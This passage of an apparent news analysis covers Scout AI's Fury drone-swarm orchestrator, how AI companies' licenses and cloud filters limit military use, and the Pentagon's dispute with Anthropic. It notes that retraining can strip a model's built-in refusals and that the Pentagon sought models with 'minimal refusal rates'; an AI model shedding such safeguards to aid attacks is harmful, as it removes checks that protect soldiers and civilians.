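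OpenAI puts more weight on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controls, and its security-cleared staff help oversee their use. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This makes sense for a model that steers a drone, but not for an orchestrator. Fury's large planning model can reportedly run in a secure cloud, where it could still decide which truck a drone attacks. OpenAI's filters and staff would have to catch anyone using the models this way.

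The Pentagon may also have wanted AI models with fewer built-in limits. One document released in September describes OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and officials dispute whether the final contract included those words, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders* (2026).

SpaceXAI does not seem to have published comparable limits on weapons work. In 2015, Musk signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, so the company's entry into a drone-swarm contest suggests his views have shifted, or at least that he trusts the Pentagon to keep people in control.

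### Fury's dependence on other companies' models

These policies matter to Scout AI because it built Fury on other companies' models. According to TechSpot, Adcock told *WIRED* that the company retrains foundation models from "hyperscalers", the giant cloud computing companies, to turn a general AI into "a warfighter". Scout AI has not named the models or their licenses.

If Scout AI used a closed model, which customers normally reach over the internet, its owner could set conditions, change the model or cut off access. Vehicles would also need a working radio link to reach the model. MeriTalk reported in April that defense contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they may use it elsewhere.

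An open-weight model suits Fury better because its developer publishes the parameters, which Scout AI can then copy, retrain and run on a vehicle. Some of these models come with the Apache 2.0 or MIT license, both of which allow any use, including weapons. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models, by contrast, prohibits military uses, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors. A version of Fury built on Llama could probably serve the US Army under that exception, but Scout AI might need Meta's permission to sell it to a foreign army.

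The owner of an open model can't disable copies that customers have already downloaded. But it could release its next model under stricter terms, or not release it, and Fury would then depend on an aging base model until Scout AI found another. A company can therefore affect Fury through its choice of license even if it never deals with the Pentagon.

Retraining can also remove limits that the original developer built in. Many general-purpose models refuse to help plan an attack, but a military model has to help with at least some lawful ones. The remaining limits would have to come from Scout AI and the military. Collin Otis has said that Fury works under defined rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. The company says its safeguards follow US defense rules and the Geneva Conventions, but it hasn't explained how the software applies them.

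The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to Scout AI. If a supplier's ability to influence its model is a security risk, a company that retrains its model every night poses that risk too. The Pentagon may worry less about Scout AI because the company has not asked for limits on how the military uses Fury. A safer arrangement would let the Army keep a tested copy of Fury that Scout AI can't change without permission.

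### The market that refusals leave open

Google's withdrawal and Anthropic's exclusion removed two very wealthy competitors from the market for military orchestrators. OpenAI's cloud-only policy also leaves other companies to supply the models that run on vehicles, where Scout AI has most of its experience. But Scout AI still competes with OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the defense software company Palantir, which all advanced in the swarm contest, and with direct rivals in self-driving military vehicles, such as Overland AI.

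The Pentagon's response to the dispute could help small suppliers. Michael said it was a mistake to rely on a single model and that the first priority was "to get multiple models", because the leading company changes so often. Using several models makes it easier for a newcomer to win a first contract, but also for the Pentagon to replace that newcomer later.

Adcock was also recruiting, as his remark went on to invite engineers to "come build Fury". An engineer who wants to work on weapons may prefer a company where colleagues don't petition against that work. A few good hires could help such a small company more than having one fewer competitor in a contest.

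### Arguments for and against supplying weapons AI

Scout AI says its mission is to build the world's largest robot army "for the good guys" and that the United States has a "moral imperative" to outpace countries like China. The reasoning is that a strong military deters attacks, and that an army without capable robots would have to send soldiers to do dangerous jobs that machines could do. Amodei agrees with much of this, and Anthropic cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue. But a drone that mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one can kill the soldiers it was supposed to protect, so protecting soldiers is also a reason to hold back a weapon that isn't ready.

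Models similar to Fury can fail after modest changes in their surroundings, which supports Amodei's caution. Defenders of weapons work can reply that models improve only if somebody develops and tests them, and that the Pentagon, not the supplier, decides when a weapon is ready. These are good reasons to do the research, some of which Anthropic offered to do, but weaker reasons to drop a contractual limit now, because the developer often knows more about a model's failures than the buyer does. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, accepts that the military needs AI to stay competitive but warns that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely.

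The Pentagon's best argument is that voters elect the government that commands the armed forces, and Congress can restrict how those forces fight, but nobody elected Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. If every supplier could add its own rules, a commander might discover during an operation that a company had prohibited something the law allows. Anthropic answers that it has never wanted a role in operational decisions and wants only two exceptions, which cover broad categories of use. It also accepts that the Pentagon may choose other contractors.

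The democratic argument therefore justifies buying from someone else, but not punishing a company for the terms it offers. If the government can blacklist a supplier for refusing, other companies may agree to uses they consider unsafe and keep their doubts to themselves. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges. But when the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against a serious concern, that judges would be managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

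Critics of weapons AI also fear an arms race. Two countries might both prefer to test autonomous drones for five more years, but if each would rather rush than wait alone, both will probably rush and end up with less reliable weapons. One company's refusal can't solve this problem, as the Pentagon showed when it replaced most of its classified uses of Claude in about six months. Governments would have to agree on limits, and the talks in Geneva have not produced any so far.

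A refusal can still influence what other companies ask for. OpenAI adopted both of Anthropic's limits as stated red lines, even if its contract enforces them less strictly, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Otis responds to the arms-race worry by saying that "our adversaries are sprinting and we must outpace them". China's progress may well be a reason to invest in Fury, but the Army can't judge from that progress how much testing Fury needs before soldiers rely on it.
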